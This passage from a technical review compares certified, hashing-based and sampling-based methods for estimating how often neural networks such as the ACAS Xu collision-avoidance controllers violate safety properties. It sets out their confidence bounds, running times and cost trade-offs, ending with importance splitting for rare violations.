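Boetius and colleagues also compared their algorithm with two earlier certified methods. SpaceScanner had taken an average of 33 minutes per problem to measure how ACAS Xu network 1_1 responds to small changes in its input. The new algorithm took 21 seconds on similar problems, on slower hardware, but only two of the five inputs varied in these tests. FairSquare checks whether a network gives two groups of people a particular result equally often. On networks with one or two hidden neurons, its median time for the problems both tools solved was 44 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the new algorithm.

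### Regions from regression trees

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to find cuts that fit the border between safe and unsafe inputs better than cutting boxes in half. Their algorithm also takes the most probable undecided box first. It runs the network on random points in the box, favours those with outputs near the safety threshold, and fits a regression tree to them, which is a series of cuts that groups points with similar outputs. Each leaf of the tree is a smaller box, which CROWN then tries to prove safe or unsafe. Undecided leaves go back into the queue.

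The samples affect only where the cuts go. A bad sample can waste time, but a region counts toward the final interval only after CROWN verifies it, so the interval has no failure probability.

Li and colleagues tested φ2 on nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. Unlike Katz and colleagues, they count an input as unsafe if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Their regression trees produced intervals 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide in 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics card. ProbStar, an earlier tool for ReLU networks, produced intervals 4.6 to 12 points wide in 145 to 747 seconds on ordinary processors. ProbStar proved a slightly larger share of the inputs unsafe on eight of the nine networks, but the regression trees' intervals were narrower overall because the trees proved a much larger share safe.

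A basic branch-and-bound program did not reach the required precision within two hours on any of these networks. It always cut the longest side, so the comparison doesn't show that regression trees are better than the BaBSB rule.

### The cost of more inputs

The main objection to all these box-splitting methods is that the undecided volume shrinks slowly when the network has many inputs. With d inputs, halving the undecided volume multiplies the number of boxes on the border by 2^(d−1), which is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 256 for nine.

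The ACAS Xu results fit this pattern fairly well. With five inputs, 60 times as much computing should make the interval about 60^(1/4), or 2.8, times narrower. Between one minute and one hour, the intervals became 2.6 times narrower for networks 4_3 and 5_8, and 7.4 times narrower for 4_9. At the predicted rate, halving the interval again would take about 16 hours.

Marzari and colleagues give an example in which five inputs are each halved 12 times. This divides each input into 4,096 intervals and the domain into 4,096⁵, or about 10¹⁸, regions. They understate the number as 5 × 2¹², which would take 28 hours at 5 seconds per region. Exact counting is possible only because the counter can classify most of the domain as safe or unsafe in large regions.

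Their results with 9 and 13 inputs are also weaker than they look. For the 9-input robots, the property fixes seven distance readings to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the direction and distance of the robot's goal vary widely, so the border probably depends mainly on those two inputs.

Boetius and colleagues came closer to their algorithm's limit in a benchmark based on US census data, where they checked a ten-neuron network for equal treatment of men and women. The algorithm succeeded in less than half an hour with up to seven personal characteristics, but did not succeed within an hour with eight. When they kept four characteristics and enlarged the network to 10,000 neurons, the running time hardly changed. However, the larger networks were no more accurate, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple.

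Regression trees do not remove the problem either. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided. Those runs took at most 34 seconds on a graphics card and ignored regions with a probability below 0.1%, so longer runs could do better. Still, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same exponential growth in the worst case.

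### BaB-prob: split on neurons, measure by sampling

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on whether a hidden neuron is active or inactive, as Reluplex does, rather than on the inputs. Once each hidden neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the safety border within the region is flat.

In the two-input example, splitting on both neurons determines which points in the square are violations. Where x₂ is less than a third of x₁, the second neuron is inactive and every point is a violation. This triangle covers 16.7% of the square. Where both neurons are active, the output is 10x₂ − 8x₁, which gives a second triangle of violations covering 23.3%. The total is exactly 40%, while the box counter still had 21.9% of the square undecided after 45 boxes.

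These regions are hard to measure. The volume of a box is the product of its sides, but a region with many slanted faces (a polytope) has no such simple formula. Boetius and colleagues avoided neuron splitting for this reason. BaB-prob uses verification to determine which regions are safe and random sampling to measure their size. For each probability it needs, it draws 100,000 random inputs and counts how many satisfy the region's linear inequalities.

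BaB-prob doesn't need to fix every neuron. For each branch, it computes linear bounds on the output and uses them to estimate a lower and an upper bound on the branch's safe probability. It then splits the branch with the largest gap between the two. The order in which it splits neurons matters, because the bounds on neurons in later layers are loose until neurons in earlier layers are fixed. One version works through the layers in order, and another also considers how much each split is likely to improve the output bound. The first did better on most fully connected networks, and the second on most convolutional image networks.

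Wang and Tsiotras tested whether networks were safe with at least 95% probability under small random changes to an input. Each method had a graphics card and 120 seconds per problem. The table gives the share of problems solved, and each row uses the better version of BaB-prob.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Box splitting (Boetius and colleagues) | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised networks | 4 | 100% | 95% |
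| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Box splitting is clearly better for ACAS Xu, which has few inputs and 300 hidden neurons. On the digit networks, it did not solve a larger share than PROVEN, a method that computes linear bounds once without splitting. These networks have 784 inputs, so splitting each input once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

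BaB-prob has limits too. It solved 57% of the problems on digit classifiers with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, which were among the largest fully connected networks tested. Wang and Tsiotras left out some larger models that did not fit in the graphics card's memory. They also tested only whether the safe probability passes 95%, which is easier than finding a narrow interval for it.

Sampling reintroduces a failure probability, which Wang and Tsiotras calculate with Bernstein's inequality, a concentration bound for sums of independent random quantities. Suppose BaB-prob estimates that at least 96% of the inputs are safe. The calculated chance that the true figure is below 95% is negligible if those inputs all lie in one branch, but could be as high as 0.6% if they are spread over thousands of small branches, each with its own sampling error.

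The calculated confidence was above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems solved, but the formula applies to a single check at a time fixed in advance. BaB-prob checks its estimates before every new split and stops when they support an answer, so it has many chances to stop because of an unrepresentative sample. If each of 1,000 checks had a 0.01% chance of giving a false answer, the union bound would guarantee only 90% confidence for the whole run.

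## Plain Monte Carlo sampling and the price of accuracy

Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws n inputs uniformly at random from the domain, runs the network on each one, and reports the share that are violations. It needs no verifier, search tree or access to the network's weights. A method that takes hours to estimate a violation rate should either be more accurate than this or provide something sampling can't.

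### Two ways to calculate the margin of error

If the violation rate is p, each random input is a violation with probability p. The number of violations k among n independent samples follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The estimate k/n equals p on average, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel as n grows.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the estimate misses by a margin h or more, in either direction:

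Pr[ |k/n − p| ≥ h ] ≤ 2 × exp(−2nh²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the number of samples needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2h²).

At 99% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes about 26,500 samples, and a tenth of a point takes about 2.65 million. *MCPA* (2019) uses the same formula to estimate how often a property holds when a program runs.

The formula does not depend on the network's size or number of inputs, because each sample records only whether the network failed. An image classifier with 3,072 inputs needs no more samples than a collision-avoidance network with five, although each sample takes longer to run. By contrast, a method that splits the domain into boxes may need many times more boxes for each extra input.

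Hoeffding's bound has to hold for every possible rate, including 50%, where the estimates vary most. An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is usually narrower because it uses the observed count. At 99% confidence, it excludes a rate if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is below 0.5%, or if the probability of a count at least as low is below 0.5%.

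In the two-input example network from the first section, violations fill 40% of the square. Suppose 1,000 random points include 412 violations. Hoeffding's bound gives an interval of 36.1% to 46.3%, and the exact binomial interval is 37.2% to 45.3%. If the true rate were 37.2%, a count of 412 or more would occur only 0.5% of the time. At 45.3%, a count of 412 or fewer would be equally unlikely.

The difference is much larger for small rates. If the true rate is 1%, an exact binomial interval reaches a margin of 0.1 percentage points with about 67,000 samples instead of 2.65 million. The user doesn't need to know the rate beforehand, since the interval is calculated from the count. However, both formulas assume that the number of samples was fixed in advance, so someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good needs a different calculation.

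### Researchers who rely on sampling

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that uses random tests alone to decide whether a network's violation rate is below a chosen threshold, with a chosen tolerance and failure probability. Because PROVERO only needs to run the network, it also works on networks whose outputs are partly random.

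Baluta and colleagues applied PROVERO to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change a classifier's answer. Most research measures how small such a change can be, but they measured the share of changes within a given distance that are adversarial. The two measures can rank networks differently. Network A's nearest adversarial example may be further away than network B's, yet a larger share of the changes within the given distance may be adversarial for A. B is then the better choice for randomized smoothing, which uses the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input.

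Baluta and colleagues also designed PROVERO to avoid the large number of samples that very precise estimates need. They calculate that a simple estimate with a margin of 0.05 points and 99% confidence needs more than 55 million samples. At 70.9 milliseconds per image, a 152-layer image network would take over 1,083 hours to process them on a graphics card. PROVERO uses fewer samples by testing the threshold directly instead of estimating the rate first, and it certified large networks within an hour.

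The figure of 55 million comes from a looser formula than Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's formula requires about 10.6 million samples, and an exact binomial interval would need about 2.4 million if the rate were near 10%, the threshold in their example. Even 2.4 million samples would take 47 hours at the same speed, so sampling can be time-consuming when each run of the network is slow.

Marzari, the first author of the CountingProVe paper, has since used plain sampling too, in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026). The paper studies controllers with a memory, called the hidden state, that summarises what the controller has observed so far. Their tool, RNN-ProVe, estimates how often a controller chooses an undesired action across the hidden states that could occur. It draws hidden states at random,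 uses a trained classifier to discard the impossible ones, and tests the controller on the rest.

Their guarantee uses Hoeffding's bound twice, once for the classifier's error rate and once for the violation rate. In their example, the total margin is five percentage points at 99.9% confidence. One point covers the classifier's measured error, two cover the uncertainty in that measurement, and two cover the uncertainty from sampling violations. The last two parts require about 10,400 samples each.

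On a small navigation task, RNN-ProVe drew a million hidden states, kept the 127,359 that a classifier judged reachable, and estimated a violation rate of 1.42% in 0.03 seconds. A method based on linear bounds took 223 seconds to get 1.44%. When Marzari and Marchesini removed the classifier and sampled all hidden states uniformly, the estimate rose to 23.87%. A million samples make that figure very precise, but most of the sampled states could never occur. Sampling estimates the violation rate over the domain sampled, so the choice of domain matters as much as the number of samples.

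*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) estimates how often a classifier's answer stays the same when some input features are fixed and the others vary. On this task, Monte Carlo sampling was about as precise as hashing-based approximate model counting and significantly faster. The paper notes that the sampling guarantee is additive, whereas the hashing guarantee is multiplicative.

Finally, sampling requires only a way to draw inputs from the distribution. The branch-and-bound algorithm in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) needs a formula for the probability of any box, and it takes extra steps to handle domains that are not boxes. If an airline had a realistic simulator of encounters between aircraft, it could use sampling to estimate the failure rate in those encounters without writing down their distribution.

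### What a narrower interval costs CountingProVe

CountingProVe's accuracy depends mainly on the tolerance factor β. The proof of its lower bound requires

t = log₂(1/δ) / β

runs for each end of the interval, so a smaller β takes more runs. In return, it shrinks each estimate by less.

Even perfect cuts would not reduce the width to zero. Suppose every cut divided the violations exactly in half, so that every run returned the same estimate. The lower end would be 2^(−β) × p. The upper end comes from a lower bound on the safe rate, so it would be 1 − 2^(−β) × (1 − p). Subtracting one from the other leaves

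width = 1 − 2^(−β),

whatever the violation rate is.

Marzari and colleagues published intervals for three values of β on the two-input network, whose true rate is 55.22%. The table compares them with the intervals that perfectly even cuts would give, which follow from the formula but are not in the paper.

| β | Runs per end | Interval with even cuts | Published interval | Width with even cuts | Published width | Time |
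|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.46% to 55.84% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 1.4 points | 3.37 points | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.52% to 58.22% | 51.36% to 59.17% | 6.7 points | 7.81 points | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.52% to 84.17% | 19.39% to 84.35% | 64.6 points | 64.96 points | 32 s |

The formula accounts for nearly all of the width for the two larger values of β. With β = 1.5, CountingProVe finishes in half a minute but multiplies every estimate by 0.35, so the interval is far too wide to be useful. Running time is roughly proportional to the number of runs, at about three seconds each.

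Lowering the confidence saves time without changing the width much. With β = 0.02, reducing the runs from 350 to 137 lowered the stated confidence from 99% to 85%, shortened the time from 34 minutes to 14, and increased the width from 3.37 points to 3.48. The number of runs affects the confidence, while the width depends on β and on how evenly the cuts divide the violations.

### The cost of uneven cuts

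With β = 0.02, an even split at each cut explains only 1.4 of the 3.37 points. Most of the rest probably comes from cuts that divide the violations or the safe points unevenly. CountingProVe places each cut at the median of a random sample, so larger samples should give more even cuts. Marzari and colleagues tested this on the same network with five sample sizes.

| Samples per cut | Published interval | Width | Width beyond the 1.4 points | Time |
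|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 52.59% to 66.36% | 13.8 points | 12.4 points | 13 min |
| 1 million | 51.45% to 57.2% | 5.74 points | 4.4 points | 24 min |
| 1.5 million | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.37 points | 2.0 points | 34 min |
| 3 million | 53.41% to 56.63% | 3.21 points | 1.8 points | 40 min |
| 5 million | 54.17% to 56.42% | 2.24 points | 0.9 points | 60 min |

The table supports this explanation. Taking ten times as many samples removed more than 90% of the extra width, but the run took almost five times as long.

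When a cut is at the median of m sampled violations, the number of violations on the kept side typically differs from half the total by roughly 1/√m of that half, or 0.08% for 1.5 million samples. These errors partly cancel out, so they build up to only about 0.34% over 17 cuts. CountingProVe's result is the smallest of 350 estimates, which is usually about 2.9 times that far below the average, or 1% too low. The safe rate is underestimated in the same way, so the two ends together should add about one percentage point to the width.

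The published interval is two points wider than it would be with even cuts, so sampled medians account for only about half of the excess. At 500,000 samples, the calculation predicts 1.7 extra points, but the table shows 12.4. Most of these are at the upper end, 66.36%, while the lower end is within two points of its best value. Since only the smallest estimate counts, one unlucky run out of 350 could have caused this. The lower end was worse with a million samples than with half a million, so luck also affects the other rows.

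Small violation rates make the medians less reliable. On ACAS Xu network 2_1, where about 0.75% of inputs violate φ2, cuts that split the violations evenly would give an interval of 0.74% to 2.12%, but the published interval is 0.45% to 5.01%. CountingProVe used three million samples per cut. In the pseudocode, these samples are all violations, but finding that many would take about 400 million random points for the first cut alone. Presumably the program draws three million points and estimates the median from whatever violations it finds, which would be about 22,500 for the first cut.

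In tests on φ2, a finer grid also gave narrower intervals but took longer. The intervals were 65 points wide with inputs rounded to one decimal digit, 2.8 points wide with three digits, and 2.2 points wide with five. The tests took 213, 242 and 315 minutes respectively.

### How the costs grow

For a narrow interval of width w, CountingProVe needs about ln(1/δ)/w runs per end if the cuts are even. Plain sampling needs 2 × ln(2/δ)/w² samples, because the margin h is half the width. Halving the width therefore doubles the number of CountingProVe runs and quadruples the number of plain samples. The next table applies both formulas at 99% confidence and splits CountingProVe's failure probability between the two ends.

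| Width | CountingProVe runs for both ends, with even cuts | Plain samples, Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 102 | 1,060 |
| 1 point | 1,056 | 106,000 |
| 0.1 points | 10,600 | 10.6 million |
| 0.01 points | 106,000 | 1.06 billion |

For an interval of width w, plain sampling needs about 1/w times as many samples as CountingProVe needs runs. But a run takes much more computation than a sample, so CountingProVe would save work only if a run took less computation than 1/w evaluations of the network. For a width of 0.1 percentage points, that is 1,000 evaluations.

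With 17 cuts and 1.5 million samples per cut, one run evaluates the network on at least 25 million points. The two methods would then need the same number of evaluations, about 7 × 10¹⁵ each, at a width of about four millionths of a percentage point. That many evaluations would take decades even at ten million per second.

Even that comparison favours CountingProVe, because it assumes that the same sample size always produces sufficiently even cuts. For the median errors to shrink in proportion to the width w, the sample size for every cut of every run must grow as 1/w², as it does in plain sampling. The number of runs also grows.

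The slower growth in runs could matter if the even cuts came from something other than sampling, such as a symmetry in the network that guarantees equal numbers of violations on both sides of a line. It would also help if running the network were very slow and verifying a small region were fast. Neither condition holds in the published experiments, where the networks are small and fast and the cuts come from random samples.

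### The two methods on the same networks

For the network with a rate of 55.22%, CountingProVe took 34 minutes to produce an interval 3.37 percentage points wide. Plain sampling can produce an interval of that width at 99% confidence with about 9,300 samples using Hoeffding's bound, or about 5,800 using an exact binomial interval. CountingProVe uses 1.5 million samples to place a single cut. If it draws that many for each of 17 cuts per run, the 700 runs that compute the interval's two ends evaluate the network about 18 billion times in total.

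CountingProVe draws the samples for its first cut from the whole domain, so the share of violations among 1.5 million of them already estimates the violation rate, with a margin of 0.13 percentage points at 99% confidence. This interval would be less than a tenth as wide as the one the algorithm eventually returns. Marzari and colleagues note that the sampling step estimates the number of violations in the current region, but the algorithm uses the samples only to choose the cut.

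In published timings for ACAS Xu network 2_1, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to return an interval of 0.45% to 5.01% for the violation rate. In the later ε-ProVe paper, Marzari and colleagues drew a million random inputs for the same network and property, which took 0.6 seconds and gave a violation rate of 0.75%. They did not publish a margin of error, but Hoeffding's bound gives an interval of 0.59% to 0.91%, and the exact binomial interval is about 0.73% to 0.77%, roughly a hundredth as wide as CountingProVe's.

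CountingProVe ran on a desktop PC with an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super graphics card, while the sampling ran on a computer with an Apple M2 chip. Because the hardware differed, the exact ratio of the times, about 25,000, is unreliable. But the M2 is not thousands of times faster than the desktop PC, so the hardware can't explain most of the gap.

The next table adds the certified intervals that Boetius and colleagues got from an hour of branch and bound on three other networks. The sampling intervals are calculated from the published estimates.

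| Network, property φ2 | CountingProVe, about 4 hours | Branch and bound, 1 hour | One million samples, about 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 1.3% to 3.61% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.41% to 1.47% |
| 4_9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.14% to 0.16% |
| 5_8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.22% to 2.30% |

Sampling gives the narrowest interval on all three, at 99% confidence, and CountingProVe gives the widest.

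The two papers by Marzari and colleagues have 33 networks in common for φ2, and every sampling estimate lies within CountingProVe's interval for the same network. (The later paper gives identical rates for networks 3_6 and 4_7, possibly because of a copying error.) This agreement is good evidence that CountingProVe's program works correctly, since the two methods calculate the rate in very different ways.

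All 33 estimates are in the lower half of CountingProVe's interval. CountingProVe computes the lower bound by shrinking the violation rate, so for a rate of 1% the factor 2^(−β) lowers the bound by only about 0.014 points. It computes the upper bound by shrinking the safe rate, which is close to 100%, so the same factor raises the bound by almost 1.4 points. Uneven cuts raise it further. As a result, CountingProVe's upper bounds on these networks are never below 2.5%, even when the true rate is zero.

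The wide intervals make it hard to choose the safest of several networks, which is one of the main purposes of counting. The published CountingProVe intervals for 34 networks on φ2 all overlap, since the highest lower end is 2.35% and the lowest upper end is 2.50%, so they do not prove that any of these networks is safer than another. A million samples are enough to separate many of them. For example, the estimates for networks 2_1 and 2_4 are 0.75% and 0.91%, each with a margin of less than 0.03 percentage points.

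### What the other methods offer in return

CountingProVe would be much slower than plain sampling even if its runs were done in parallel. Its published times come from unoptimised code that does the runs one after another, but 246 minutes divided among 700 runs is still about 21 seconds per run. With 700 computers each doing one run, it would therefore take far longer than a million plain samples took on one computer. Plain sampling is also easy to run in parallel.

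A better argument is that the lower bound's error is multiplicative. When the violation rate is small, shrinking the estimate by 1.4% lowers it very little, whereas a fixed additive margin can be larger than the rate itself. If the cuts were perfectly even, CountingProVe would return a lower bound of 0.74% for a rate of 0.75%.

Its actual cuts are less even than that. On the 32 shared networks with violations, the lower bounds ranged from 39% to 93% of the sampling estimates, with a median of 82%. For network 2_1, the bound was only 60% of the estimate, and about 4,000 plain samples would typically give an equally good lower bound if it were computed from the binomial distribution instead of Hoeffding's bound. The binomial calculation adapts to small rates, so plain sampling isn't limited to additive guarantees.

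The multiplicative error is therefore no advantage on the published benchmarks, but it could be one at much smaller violation rates, because the number of plain samples needed for a given relative error is inversely proportional to the rate. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is orders of magnitude faster, but object that it can miss a very small violation rate. This is a fair concern for rates around one in a million, but the lowest non-zero rate among the shared ACAS Xu networks is 0.15%, at which a million samples contain about 1,500 violations.

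CountingProVe also counts the violations in each leaf exactly, but this adds little because an exact count can't correct an uneven cut made higher in the tree. Exact counting would be more useful for finding tiny clusters of violations that random points miss, although a run can find such a cluster only if the coin tosses lead to it.

Exact counting is much more valuable when it covers the whole domain, as in branch and bound. Sampling can't prove that the violation rate is below 3%, however narrow the interval, but an hour of branch and bound proved it for all three networks in the table above. An hour is a reasonable time to spend on a network that will control an aircraft.

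The best argument for ε-ProVe is that it finds the safe regions, while plain sampling only estimates their total size. A controller could check whether the current input is in one of ε-ProVe's safe boxes and switch to a backup system if it isn't. But ε-ProVe is slower and less accurate than sampling at estimating the safe rate. On the same M2 computer, it took 26.9 seconds for network 2_1, compared with 0.6 seconds for sampling.

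Plain sampling gives some information about where violations occur. A million samples on network 2_1 include about 7,500 violations, which engineers could add to the training data. But these points don't show whether the inputs between them are safe. One could divide the domain into boxes and calculate a separate binomial interval for each, but that is close to what ε-ProVe already does with its 3,500 samples per region.

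## When violations are rare or absent

Plain sampling gave the narrowest intervals on ACAS Xu, but the networks in that comparison either had violation rates of at least 0.15% or had no violations. Researchers who favour verification argue that sampling can miss much smaller rates, and such rates can matter. A controller that makes one decision per second and fails on 1.2 inputs in a million will fail about once every ten days, assuming its inputs are spread evenly over the domain.

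### The experiment with a million samples

Marzari and colleagues tested this argument on one network in the paper that introduced ProVe_SLR, their faster exact counter. The network has three inputs, each between 0 and 1, two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, and one output that should be positive. A million random samples included no violations, which they took to mean that the domain had none. ProVe_SLR then returned a violation rate of 0.00012%, or 1.2 in a million. They concluded that safety-critical work needs more accurate methods, such as CountingProVe with ProVe_SLR as its exact counter.

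The experiment shows that a network can be unsafe even if its sampled violation rate is 0%. Such a result is not unusual when the true rate is 1.2 in a million, because about 30% of million-point samples would contain no violations. A sample of four million points would have a 99% probability of including at least one. It would take about two seconds at the speed at which the same research group sampled ACAS Xu networks, which was about two million points per second.

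Marzari and colleagues did not report how long ProVe_SLR took. They also did not run CountingProVe on this network, so the experiment is not evidence for the method they recommend.

With only three inputs, one could test every point on a fine grid. A grid with a step of 0.001 has about a billion points. Testing them all would take roughly eight minutes at the same speed and should reveal about 1,200 violations.

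### What zero observed violations prove

If the violation rate is p, the probability that n random points are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives an upper bound on the rate when a sample contains no violations:

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), or approximately ln(1/δ)/n.

If a million random samples contain no violations, the true violation rate is at most 4.6 in a million, with 99% confidence. The true rate in the experiment was 1.2 in a million, so sampling would have given a correct answer if Marzari and colleagues had reported this bound instead of 0%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a much weaker bound of about 1,500 in a million, because it doesn't take into account that the count was zero.

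The next table shows how many samples it takes to rule out a given violation rate with 99% confidence. If the rate is that high, the same number of samples has a 99% chance of including at least one violation.

| Violation rate | Samples | Time at two million per second |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 2 seconds |
| One in a billion | 4.6 billion | 38 minutes |
| One in a trillion | 4.6 trillion | 27 days |

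A complete verifier can prove, sometimes quickly, that the violation rate is exactly zero, which no number of random samples can do. In tests by Marzari and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved φ2 on ACAS Xu network 3_3 in 74 seconds. Sampling for the same time would test about 150 million points and, if all were safe, would show only that the rate was below about one in 32 million.

α,β-CROWN also found violations on three other networks in about 8 seconds each, but this says little about how well it finds rare ones, because the violation rates of these networks are between 1.2% and 2.7%. Random sampling would typically find a violation on each of them within the first hundred points.

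### ε-ProVe accepts rare violations

ε-ProVe starts by testing 3,500 random points from the whole domain. If one input in 10,000 is a violation, all 3,500 points are safe with a probability of 0.9999³⁵⁰⁰, or about 70%. In that case, ε-ProVe labels the whole domain safe and stops. On the network from the small-rate experiment, it would do so in 99.6% of runs.

This is consistent with its guarantee, because with R = 99.5% an accepted region may contain up to 0.5% violations, 50 times the rate in the first example. But a user could mistake "100% safe" for a proof that there are no violations.

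Marzari and colleagues report that ε-ProVe accepted the whole domain for φ2 on network 3_3 in 0.4 seconds, and for φ3 on networks 1_3, 1_4 and 1_5 in 0.7 seconds each. These answers are right, and Marzari and colleagues confirmed the first with VeriNet, a formal verifier. But ε-ProVe would probably have given the same answers if one input in 100,000 had been a violation. When it accepts the whole domain after one round, the evidence is the same as from 3,500 plain random samples with no violations, which bounds the violation rate below 0.13% at 99% confidence.

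ε-ProVe splits a region only after sampling both safe and unsafe points there, so splitting doesn't help it find the first violation. Sampling can also miss rare violations in small regions. The exact counter found violations in two accepted regions, whose violation rates were low enough to pass the test 34% and 18% of the time.

### CountingProVe loses small clusters

CountingProVe also relies on random points to find violations, and it cuts at random when it finds none. A random cut usually leaves a small cluster of violations entirely on one side, and the coin toss discards that cluster half the time. If even one run discards all the violations, it returns 0%, which becomes the lower bound.

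Suppose CountingProVe runs on the network from the small-rate experiment, drawing 1.5 million points before each cut, and the violations form one cluster. The first sample would contain no violations in about 17% of runs, and half of these runs would lose the whole cluster at the first cut. About 29 of 350 runs would therefore return 0% because of the first cut alone, and later cuts would add more, so the lower bound would almost certainly be 0%.

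A verifier could reduce this problem. The proof of the lower bound holds for any cut, so when sampling finds no violations, the algorithm could use a complete verifier to search for one and cut there. Some cuts would then be better informed, but a single violation is weak evidence of where the median of all the violations lies.

In the published ACAS Xu tests, a million samples found many violations on every network where CountingProVe returned a positive lower bound. The tests therefore do not show that CountingProVe can detect violations that sampling would miss.

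### CountingProVe on safe networks

Marzari and colleagues also tested CountingProVe on φ3, a property that holds on all five networks they report. They present these tests as a check that the bounds are correct. The table also includes the two φ2 results with a lower bound of zero.

| Property and network | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| φ3, 1_1 | 0% to 2.26% | 215 min |
| φ3, 1_2 | 0% to 2.88% | 216 min |
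| φ3, 1_3 | 0% to 2.30% | 215 min |
| φ3, 1_4 | 0% to 2.47% | 218 min |
| φ3, 1_5 | 0% to 2.48% | 214 min |
| φ2, 3_2 | 0% to 2.50% | 243 min |
| φ2, 3_3 | 0% to 2.54% | 245 min |

All the intervals for the safe networks are correct, but none shows that its network is safe. For φ2 on network 3_3, CountingProVe took about 200 times as long as α,β-CROWN and gave a much weaker answer.

Marzari and colleagues say that their φ2 table includes only networks with violations, but it includes 3_3, which their own verifier run proved safe. The presence of 3_2 in the table is therefore not firm evidence that it has violations. CountingProVe's intervals for the two networks are almost the same, so they can't show whether 3_2 has violations.

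The upper bound stays above zero because the tolerance factor shrinks the estimated safe rate. When every input is safe and every cut is perfectly even, β = 0.02 still reduces the safe rate from 100% to 98.62%, which leaves an upper bound of 1.38%.

Uneven cuts explain the rest. In these tests, CountingProVe made at least 45 cuts per run, each at the median of three million sampled points. By the previous section's calculation for the two-input network, the smallest of 350 estimates should be about 1.1% too low, which raises the upper bound to about 2.5%. The five results for φ3 average 2.48%.

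Plain sampling needs very few points to match these bounds. Let U = 1 − 2^(−β) be the upper bound from perfectly even cuts. The failure probability after t runs is 2^(−βt) = (1 − U)ᵗ, which is also the formula for t random points that are all safe. On a safe network, a run of CountingProVe with perfectly even cuts therefore contributes as much to the upper bound as one random point. If all sampled points are safe, 350 give the same 1.38% bound at the same 99.2% confidence, and about 190 are enough for the 2.5% that CountingProVe reached in three and a half hours or more.

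A smaller β would lower the upper bound but require more runs. Reducing the bound to 0.01% at 99% confidence would take about 46,000 runs, even with perfect cuts. The φ3 tests took about 215 minutes each for 700 runs, 350 for each end of the interval. At that speed, 46,000 runs would take about ten days, while testing 46,000 random points would take a fraction of a second.

### Certified and hashing counters

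Certified branch and bound can, in principle, handle both rare violations and safe networks. Proving a box safe rules out every violation in it, however small the cluster. If the method proves every box safe, the violation rate is exactly zero.

Rare violations can still take a long time to measure. The lower bound stays at zero until the counter proves that a whole box is unsafe, and a small cluster of unsafe inputs contains only small boxes. On network 4_9, for example, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues still had a lower bound of zero after a minute.

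In the small-rate experiment, ProVe_SLR measured a rate that a million samples had missed, which shows what an exact counter can do. But the experiment covers only one network with three inputs, and the method needs similar results on networks with five or more, where splitting the domain takes much more work.

Verification could also make rare violations easier to find by sampling. If branch and bound proved all but a millionth of the domain safe, one could draw random points only from the undecided boxes. A violation rate of one in a billion over the whole domain would then be one in a thousand in those boxes, and a few thousand samples would probably find a violation.

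Hashing counters have a multiplicative guarantee, so in principle their relative accuracy does not depend on how rare violations are. On a grid with 1,024 values for each of the three inputs, the network from the experiment would have about 1,300 violations. Five parity constraints would leave about 40 of them in a cell for the solver to list. If the grid contained no violations, the solver would prove that there were none. But the published tests used binarized networks, so they do not show how long the solver would take on a ReLU network.

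### Importance splitting

Some statistical methods are designed for rare events. One of them, importance splitting, goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, where they call it multi-level splitting.

The method uses more information from each run of the network than plain sampling does. Plain sampling records only whether an input is a violation. Importance splitting also records how close the output is to breaking the condition, and searches near the inputs that come closest:

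1. Draw N random inputs and score each one by how close it is to being a violation.
2. Set a level that a chosen share of them, such as 10%, reach or exceed.
3. Discard the others and copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level or outside the domain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches the point at which inputs become violations. Multiply the shares that survived each round to get the violation rate.

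The small network from the first section shows how this works. Its lowest output on the unit square is −5, at the corner (1, 0). Suppose the condition is that the output must be at least −4.99. The violations then fill a triangle 0.002 wide and 0.01 high, or one hundred-thousandth of the square. A thousand random points would all miss it 99% of the time. Importance splitting would approach it through levels close to these:

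| Round | Output at or below | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.42 | 10% |
| 2 | −4.68 | 1% |
| 3 | −4.90 | 0.1% |
| 4 | −4.968 | 0.01% |
| 5 | −4.99 | 0.001% |

In each round, about a tenth of the points pass the next level, so the estimate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

The number of rounds grows only logarithmically as violations become rarer. For example, with 1,000 points, 100 steps per point and a survival share of 10%, estimating a rate of one in a billion takes nine rounds and about 900,000 runs of the network. If the moved points were independent, the typical error would be about 28% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same accuracy.

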